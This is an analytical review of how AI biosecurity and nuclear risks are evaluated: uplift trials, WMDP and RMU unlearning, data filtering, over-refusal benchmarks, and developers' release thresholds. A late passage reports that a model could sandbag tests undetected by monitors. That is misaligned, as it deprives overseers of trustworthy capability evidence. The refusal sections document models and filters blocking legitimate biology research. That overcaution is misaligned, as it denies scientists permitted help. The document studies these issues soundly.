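Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. The estimated uplift is therefore slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. With p₁ and n₁ for the success rate and size of the model group, and p₀ and n₀ for the internet group, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

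1.96 × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n₀] ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Hong and colleagues estimate that the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

How surprising this is depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Before the results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial is hard to reconcile with that gain of 15 percentage points, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is still inside the confidence interval. The forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed at all, and the trial had too few successes to measure ratios well.

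The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a substantial effect from the models. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The secondary results suggest that models may help modestly. People with models reached the cell culture goal about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the internet group. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025), but on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models. A two-sided test would roughly double the P value, to about the usual limit of 0.05. Cell culture was also one of several tasks in the trial, so one borderline result is weak evidence.

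Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is more exploratory than the main outcome. Still, the interval's upper limit makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely.

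People with models also got further through the tasks. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked in the four later tasks. (In Active Site's own summary, which uses a different breakdown, the count is 16 of 17.) These counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist through the later steps. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the model group's lead in virus production may be partly because more of its members were allowed to try.

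The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person could work for much longer than 156 hours and might become far better at using the models.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

On a simple reading, the Active Site result shows that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill. The molecular cloning task seemed to support this reading. It began with decisions that participants could make at a computer, then moved to work at the bench. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, 12 of 56 people, or 21%, succeeded at the hands-on stage.

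In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis based on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers recounted according to what each person did in their last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
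|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable selection | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. More people failed before the bench work than during it. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including on the purely computational steps, where one would expect them to be most useful.

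The researchers say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%. Nobody can know whether the people who started with a wrong plan would have managed the bench work with a right one. They may have been less able or less careful than the 29, in which case 41% is too high for the group as a whole. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Some wrong choices may have happened because participants asked vague questions or ignored a good answer, rather than because of the model.

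A rough calculation suggests that better advice could have doubled the number of people in the model group who completed the task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. This would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. If nothing else changed, success at all three core tasks might also have doubled, to about 10%. A new trial of the same size would still have a good chance of failing to detect that increase.

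Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written questions. They conclude that a future trial might find greater uplift. This seems likely, especially since handling poor questions better helps the users who most need it. But replaying conversations tests the model's advice and doesn't measure whether people would succeed with it. Of the 29 participants who had a workable plan in 2025, 17 failed anyway, and the reanalysis gives no reason to think that a newer chatbot would have helped most of them succeed.

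The reanalysis weakens the trial's evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier, but it doesn't show that the barrier is absent. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on practical technique, and least with cloning, the task with a large computational part. If tacit knowledge limited how much models could help, one would expect nearly the opposite.

### How well benchmarks predicted the results

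Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and questions about cloning. Those scores predicted the laboratory results poorly. The written study used many of the same models, and participants with only internet access had similar success rates in both studies, 5% in the written study and 6.6% in the laboratory. With models, the success rate rose to more than 17% in the written study but did not rise in the laboratory.

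Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that novices may not use all of a model's capabilities. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

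The participants' opinions support the first explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that even correct text does not.

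In the written study, molecular biology was the only test with an expert baseline on which novices with models scored below the experts, even though models alone scored far above the experts. In the laboratory, the only task on which the model group did worse was cloning, which is also molecular biology. The written result might have been a warning, though the match could easily be a coincidence. It does suggest that testing people and models together, even on paper, can reveal a problem that the model's score alone does not show.

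A trial can also underestimate how much a model could help. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The co-author still thinks the trial should lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time, and reports that several people lowered theirs somewhat.

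No one can yet convert a benchmark score into an expected amount of laboratory uplift. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so the trial gives one result for a whole generation of models. To find out whether higher scores lead to more uplift, researchers would have to repeat the trial with stronger models and similar recruits. The co-author proposes doing this about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between.

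According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The published results were already about six months old in February 2026, and the models tested are now well behind the current ones.

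### Later trials and the missing nuclear one

Planning trials have continued with newer models. Anthropic lists the virology protocol trial and another about a catastrophic biological scenario in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers have also used the design in other fields. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges with or without AI tools.

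No laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have been made public since. There also seems to be no public laboratory trial with experienced biologists, which is probably the more serious gap. Experts can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills, so they are more likely to turn a model's knowledge into results. METR acknowledges that such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial and sees room to extend the method to doctoral students and chemical synthesis.

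For nuclear weapons, the closest equivalent is the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues. Its nuclear scenarios were about acquiring and moving material, so even a large effect would have provided little evidence about weapons design or enrichment. Anthropic leaves nuclear testing to NNSA, which gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The results are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has compared people with and without a model.

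A nuclear version of the Active Site trial is hard to imagine because the bench work would require controlled materials, but a nuclear version of the February 2026 study would be quite feasible. Researchers could give participants an unclassified set of nuclear engineering questions, such as OpenAI's general set of 222, and let half of them use a model. The scores of the group without a model would also provide the human baseline that OpenAI never published. Researchers would naturally recruit novices to study a lone attacker, and working nuclear engineers, who would need harder questions, to study a state programme.

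## Risks and costs created by the tests

An outside team could run that nuclear trial only if OpenAI shared its 222 questions, and the company has reasons not to. A set of questions shows which knowledge its writers think an attacker needs, and a public set usually comes with the answers. Questions posted online can also end up in a model's training data. Keeping a test private largely avoids both problems, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of it.

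Publishing only the results also carries some risk. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* acknowledges that showing novices can perform at expert level may draw attention to models as a substitute for expertise. The researchers published because they thought hiding the finding would hold back work on safeguards and access controls. That seems right for overall scores, but a breakdown by topic is riskier because it can show where a model's safeguards are weakest.

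### What test writers publish

Li and colleagues removed sensitive questions from WMDP and put the rest online. *Deep Ignorance* says it could be fairly open about its own data and results partly because these questions cover only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Publishing the questions also lets outsiders find faults, such as correct answers that can be guessed because they are long. Ho and Berg complain that removing the sensitive questions leaves a test closer to a science quiz.

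The WMDP team is more careful with the papers behind the biology questions. Researchers have to apply for access to these 24,453 documents, presumably because a reading list chosen by experts would save an attacker more work than an exam would. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which tests how AI agents respond to biology tasks, is more restricted still. Only two of its 107 tasks are public, and access to the rest is limited. Restricting access lets the owners of a test decide who may check it. A developer with early access could also train its model on the questions without outsiders knowing.

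OpenAI published scores on its nuclear sets but kept the questions private. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, also withhold their 542 biology prompts from the public, but let developers use them before a release. The public sees a tracker of how often each model refuses. On one dangerous topic, most of the 52 models tested answered every question. The team reported this gap but replaced the topic's name with a code, a good compromise as long as the developers learn the name privately.

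*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) withholds its 15 most harmful prompts but publishes a digital fingerprint of each, calculated from its text. Anyone later approved to see the prompts can use the fingerprints to check that nobody has changed them. The fingerprints can't show whether the prompts were well chosen, so they only partly answer the complaint that readers have to take private tests on trust.

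### Using a test to remove knowledge

WMDP's second purpose was to give researchers a target for unlearning, and Li and colleagues released a method along with the questions. They call it RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers work from. RMU retrains the model on hazardous and ordinary text together. For biology, the hazardous text is the collection of papers behind the WMDP questions, and the ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. The retraining tries to make this total as small as possible:

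loss = ‖h_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one chosen layer before and after retraining. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by c, so that later layers can't use them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

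The 2024 results, in percent, were a clear advance. General knowledge here means the score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

The team tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. The most effective one lowered the model's biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the general knowledge score by 7 points.

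Corrected for guessing, Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from about 52% to about 8%. But its final score is lower than someone with no knowledge of biology could get by always picking the longest answer. A model that had lost only the facts could still have used answer length as a clue, so RMU probably also damaged its ability to read such questions. *Deep Ignorance* found something similar with circuit breaking, a related method that also scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Models treated this way did badly on biology questions even when the researchers supplied a summary containing the answer, so they would presumably give little help to a virologist asking about a paper.

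RMU also greatly lowered Zephyr-7B's scores in introductory virology and computer security, though it left college biology largely intact. The general-knowledge score barely reflects such losses. If two of its 57 subjects each fell by 28 points and the rest stayed the same, an equally weighted average would drop by only about one point. A medical student revising virology or someone defending a computer network would notice a much larger decline.

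Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazards but were less sure that the benefit of removing the knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability. The same doubt would apply to nuclear engineering.

### Filtering the training data instead

People can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a model, although filtering the training data has so far been harder to reverse than unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public study of filtering. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter, a keyword list followed by a small classifier, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version used only the keyword list and removed about one document in twelve.

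Filtering cut biology knowledge sharply, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. However, their test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college courses, and it left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. The results therefore can't show whether filtering avoids the loss of introductory virology knowledge that RMU caused.

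The filtered models could still answer questions about a text they were given, unlike the models treated with circuit breaking. The researchers see this as an advantage for companies that keep their models' weights private, because they could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use research.

Companies have disclosed little about how they filter training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that none of the developers known to filter had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

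In 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The team describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model knew only about 12% of the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a leading model. Filtering may work better at larger scale. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that it reduced the targeted ability more in larger language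 models, though their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

The Anthropic result also doesn't cover nuclear weapons, because WMDP has no nuclear questions. The team had no specific test for lost knowledge of nuclear engineering either, since the harmless subjects it examined most closely were chemistry and biology. A filter could remove much of the ordinary reactor physics, or leave in most of the material about nuclear weapons, without changing the published scores much.

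A low WMDP score is weaker evidence of safety when researchers have used WMDP to decide which knowledge to remove. RMU disrupts a model's processing of the papers used to write the biology questions, and the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list comes from the same papers. Both methods could therefore lower the WMDP score more than they reduce hazardous knowledge in general. The 122 withheld questions offer limited reassurance because they came from the same project. A better check would use questions written by a separate team that had never seen the papers.

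Chen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when choosing a classifier. They compared candidates on artificial documents and made the harmful ones by having a model answer WMDP questions. The classifier that did best on these documents failed in practice. When it was added to the filter as a second stage, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the model trained on unfiltered data.

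### Trying to separate the two kinds of knowledge

Newer methods try to limit the damage to neighbouring subjects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, allow only edits that barely affect the text a model should still understand. Write H for the model's internal representation of the hazardous text, N for a filter that keeps only the directions that the protected text hardly uses, and E for the edit. Then:

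change to the hazardous text = E × N × H

If the hazardous text uses only the same directions as the protected text, N × H is zero and no permitted edit has any effect. A developer who protects all of ordinary virology may be unable to remove the dangerous part, depending on how similarly the model represents the two. Wang and colleagues still use WMDP to judge whether their method works.

*Mark, Don't Erase* describes a method that keeps hazardous text in the training data but puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence. The researchers report that their models answered few questions correctly on the test of hazardous knowledge and kept 93% of their original MMLU score. That is a larger loss than the 2% drop for Zephyr-7B after RMU, though the models differ. Chen and colleagues object to the general approach of marking training text because the model still learns the harmful material,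 which someone might later extract. Marking does let the model learn from the legitimate science around that material.

### Wrongful refusals

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and have the model refuse to share it. Refusals are easier to adjust than training data, but recent tests suggest that they block many legitimate biology requests.

RefusalBench measures this with 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set describe the same protein-design task but change the target, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested 19 models in May 2026. The table shows the refusal rates for six of them.

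| Model | Harmless target | Dual-use target | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 3.8 |

The difference between the refusal rates for dual-use and harmless requests is a better guide to good judgement than the total number of refusals, because a model that refuses everything would score zero. However, this measure counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, although those requests also describe legitimate research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor and no more dual-use ones, but the predecessor had already refused every dual-use request, so the test couldn't have recorded an improvement.

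The figure for Kimi K2.6 looks doubtful. Marshall and colleagues found that the model refused fewer than 30% of the prompts that models should refuse, which are generally far more dangerous. One of RefusalBench's two definitions of a refusal includes off-topic and cut-off replies, so some of the replies counted as refusals may not have been refusals.

BioSecBench-Refusal contains 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The researchers think the filters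 respond to words such as "pathogen" more than to the risk. They also note that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious developer might refuse some of them deliberately.

Marshall and colleagues, who are mostly at SecureBio, found much less over-refusal. Most of the 52 models they tested answered more than 98% of the 144 benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, and the prompts it refused were mainly about topics close to dangerous subjects.

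The type of request probably explains most of the disagreement between the tests. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the benign BioTIER prompts but refused more than half of the harmless design requests in RefusalBench. The BioTIER prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual, like a student's questions, while those in the other two tests are closer to a working scientist's requests. On this evidence, refusals hinder students fairly little but can be a serious obstacle for researchers.

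Refusals especially affect researchers who use AI agents, because a refusal at any step can stop the whole job. If a filter had a 5% chance of blocking each step of a ten-step analysis, independently of the other steps, about 40% of analyses would fail.

A model can sometimes refuse more dangerous prompts without doing this much worse on benign ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts changed by no more than about two points. Scores on benign prompts seem to fall steeply at the highest refusal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the most of any model, but also had the worst score on the benign ones.

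### Chemistry and nuclear engineering

Chemistry tests have found both frequent answering and frequent refusal. Most models in DualChem answered even when they had recognised a possible misuse, and Sehwag concludes that refusal alone may not be a sufficient safeguard. But Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test by Noever and McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. How often a pharmacist is refused could therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

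The evidence on refusals in nuclear engineering is mostly indirect. Yuchi and colleagues measured correct answers, not refusals, but GPT-5.4 answered 78.9% of their textbook questions correctly, so it can't have refused more than about 21%. Refusals therefore don't seem to block ordinary coursework. Enrichment and other subjects that overlap with weapons work are harder cases. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged even discussions of the news, though a flagged conversation isn't necessarily refused.

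### Access for vetted users

Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies give ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users the original. Marshall and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for refusals. Models would refuse the most catastrophic material to nearly everyone, discuss dual-use research with verified scientists and answer all other biology questions freely. Those scientists could get answers to 149 of the 398 prompts that models would refuse to the public.

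Vetting puts people who can't prove who they are at a disadvantage. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that the company's scheme could favour selected institutions and leave academics elsewhere, including in Brazil, with blanket refusals. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* raises a similar concern about safeguards that restrict vaccine research. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is. Still, a company will find it easier to verify a large university than a small clinic or an independent laboratory.

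A company's strict refusals also protect the public less if other models will answer. The most permissive model in BioTIER answered 95% of the prompts that it should have refused. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a weaker model's advice may be wrong, so strict refusals by the leading companies still offer some protection. That protection shrinks as freely available models improve, while the strict models continue to hinder legitimate users as much as before.

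## How test results enter safety decisions and law

Before release, a model's developer judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. This judgment largely determines how often the model refuses. The evidence for it includes test scores, human trials and expert opinion.

### From a score to a safeguard

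Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

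For a model that has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that those safeguards work. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then makes a recommendation on release, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

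A high score therefore usually changes the conditions of a model's release rather than preventing it. GPT-6 Astra reached even the "Critical" level in cybersecurity in September 2026, and OpenAI still released it, with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet.

The framework doesn't say how many test thresholds a model must exceed to count as dangerous, and GPT-6 Astra's classification in biology depends on that number. The model exceeded the indicative threshold on two of the four tests for the "High" level on raw scores, and on three with refusals counted as correct. Without the two tests that OpenAI may retire, it would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other.

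OpenAI still treated the model as High as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Active Site's trial, the only large laboratory trial published so far, tested models from mid-2025 and is a poor basis for lowering the rating.

### Acting without proof in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic acted first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. After its planning trial, the company could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone with a basic technical background.

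In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological risks, though it expected to have models that could soon. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined the research abilities of its deep research product with control of a web browser. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide the kind of help that defines the level.

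Both decisions follow from the limits of rule-out tests, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. A developer whose model scores high can wait for better evidence or assume the model is dangerous. Both companies made that assumption, probably rightly, given how much harm a missed danger could cause.

The drawback is that precaution becomes routine once every strong model scores high. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating in biology and chemistry as ChatGPT agent, a much weaker system. The rating now does little to distinguish new models from one another, so it is more informative to ask how close each one is to the next level.

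### The next threshold in late 2026

OpenAI's next level is Critical, which in biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. The table gives the ordinary model's result for each test or, where OpenAI also reported a result for a version trained not to refuse, the better of the two.

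| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which viruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The model was below the level of concern on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. It came closest on the first test, where it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.529. This rule-out argument depends on biological design being a step an attacker couldn't avoid. OpenAI also names creative ideation as an important bottleneck, but none of the four tests is designed to measure it.

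A rule-out argument also assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in tests without being detected by monitors, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. The company had no evidence that the model did so in the biology tests. The possibility matters more for conclusions based on low scores than for those based on high scores, because a model cannot easily score well without the knowledge being tested.

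OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, as High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of their system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, and one of his concerns is that the models may have deliberately underperformed.

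SecureBio, an outside team, reached a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio's most useful finding was that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests that earlier models had usually refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards had also refused them all, so the safeguards would probably have blocked ordinary users anyway. But testing each layer separately is still valuable, because a working filter can hide the fact that a model has stopped refusing.

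Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model at "CB-1" could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at "CB-2" could replace rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main limit on developing new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

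OpenAI and Anthropic therefore describe their models in similar terms, as able to help novices with known weapons but not experts with new ones. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the companies use some of the same outside testers and tests, including SecureBio's, and a fault in those tests could mislead both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes, so the company's judgements from before and after the update are not strictly comparable.

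### Who gets the restricted model

Anthropic acts on its judgement by offering the same underlying model as two products, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. This is close to what Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that Anthropic restricts the public version with safeguards instead of removing hazardous knowledge from it.

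A threshold decision doesn't determine how strict those safeguards must be. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to avoid false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the change worked as intended, most of the earlier blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic was content to allow. Researchers had requests blocked unnecessarily because of where the company set its filter, which the model's test scores had not required.

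xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a narrower approach in 2025. Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on the version, and 83% to 85% on WMDP chemistry. xAI responded with filters for detailed help with certain critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that high scores indicate greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

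### Judging a model by its rivals

In its reports on its Nova models, Amazon uses scores in a weaker way, judging a result by whether it is typical of other strong models. This is somewhat reasonable because a model that has no more knowledge than its competitors adds little to what an attacker can already get. But the method can't detect a danger that all the models share.

Suppose each company accepts any score up to 3 points above the best model's on the market. Ten releases in a row could each pass this check and together raise the best score by 30 points. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

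The comparison also ignores the safeguards on the other models. If those safeguards block hazardous answers, releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards adds risk. OpenAI has a stricter rule for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival developer. It must first confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, then announce the change publicly and keep its own more protective than the rival's.

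Amazon's researchers have since proposed a better measure, uplift over a search engine, which Gupta and colleagues used in their trial. It gives a company a reason to act that doesn't depend on what its competitors have released.

### Which companies test nuclear knowledge

Developers agree much less about nuclear risk than about biology. The table summarises the positions that four of them have published.

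| Developer | Treatment of nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked for every major release until April 2025; a subject for research since then |
| Anthropic | Relied on secret testing by NNSA; current published thresholds cover chemistry and biology |
| xAI | Not evaluated for Grok 4 (August 2025) |
| Amazon | Included in a 2026 trial with human participants |

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category, which is why OpenAI's system cards from early 2025 contain nuclear scores. The other three categories were cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category had a scale from low to critical.

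In April 2025 the company introduced five criteria for the risks it would track. OpenAI developed them partly from a framework by Meta. A risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe
- "net new", meaning that the outcome was not achievable at that scale or cost, or by that kind of attacker, with the tools of 2021
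- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm is immediate or nobody can prevent it once the process has begun

OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. A nuclear explosion clearly meets the criteria of being severe and instantaneous. The main problem seems to be measurement, since the company said that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI's point about fissile material and specialised equipment bears on plausibility, and perhaps on whether a model adds anything new.

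OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a "research category", which means it studies the risk but doesn't test every release for it. The company defines the capability as helping to create a radiological threat, or enabling or significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". If it found such a capability, it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also continues to train models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, and tests whether they do.

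OpenAI's position had not changed by late 2026. The company repeated its reasons in almost the same words in May, and its conclusions about GPT-6 Astra include no nuclear rating. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows capability assessments only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's thresholds have moved in a similar direction, at least in name. In February 2026 it was measuring Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold called CBRN-4. By September it was using CB-1 and CB-2, which drop the letters for radiological and nuclear. The company's main published conclusions about weapons therefore no longer cover tests of nuclear knowledge, though these may have continued, because NNSA did that work separately and in secret.

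### Should developers leave it out?

xAI makes the case for leaving nuclear knowledge out most directly. Governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to encounter it in training and less likely to be able to repeat it. Nuclear materials are heavily monitored and hard to get. The company also instructs Grok 4 to refuse help with such weapons. It therefore did not expect AI models to improve nuclear or radiological weapons development meaningfully.

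Specialists' time is also limited, and writing reactor physics questions takes time away from biology, where more people could plausibly carry out an attack. If the physical barrier alone would prevent a nuclear attack, a nuclear score would not change the decision.

These arguments are fairly strong when applied to a lone attacker who wants a nuclear explosive, but weaker elsewhere. xAI's point about secrecy applies to classified designs, but much useful nuclear engineering is in textbooks that models already handle well. The claim that models haven't learned sensitive material is also a prediction, and testing is the obvious way to check it. Refusals can't replace testing because they don't show what a model knows.

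Radiological weapons are the clearest gap, because the physical barrier is lower and Gupta and colleagues found material uplift there. OpenAI nevertheless prioritizes research on nuclear weapons, because they would do much more harm. But expected harm also depends on probability, and the published evidence suggests that radiological weapons are the more likely threat.

The physical argument is also weak for states that already have nuclear facilities. OpenAI's definition seems to cover these states because it refers to remaining undetected, but a test designed around novices would not cover them.

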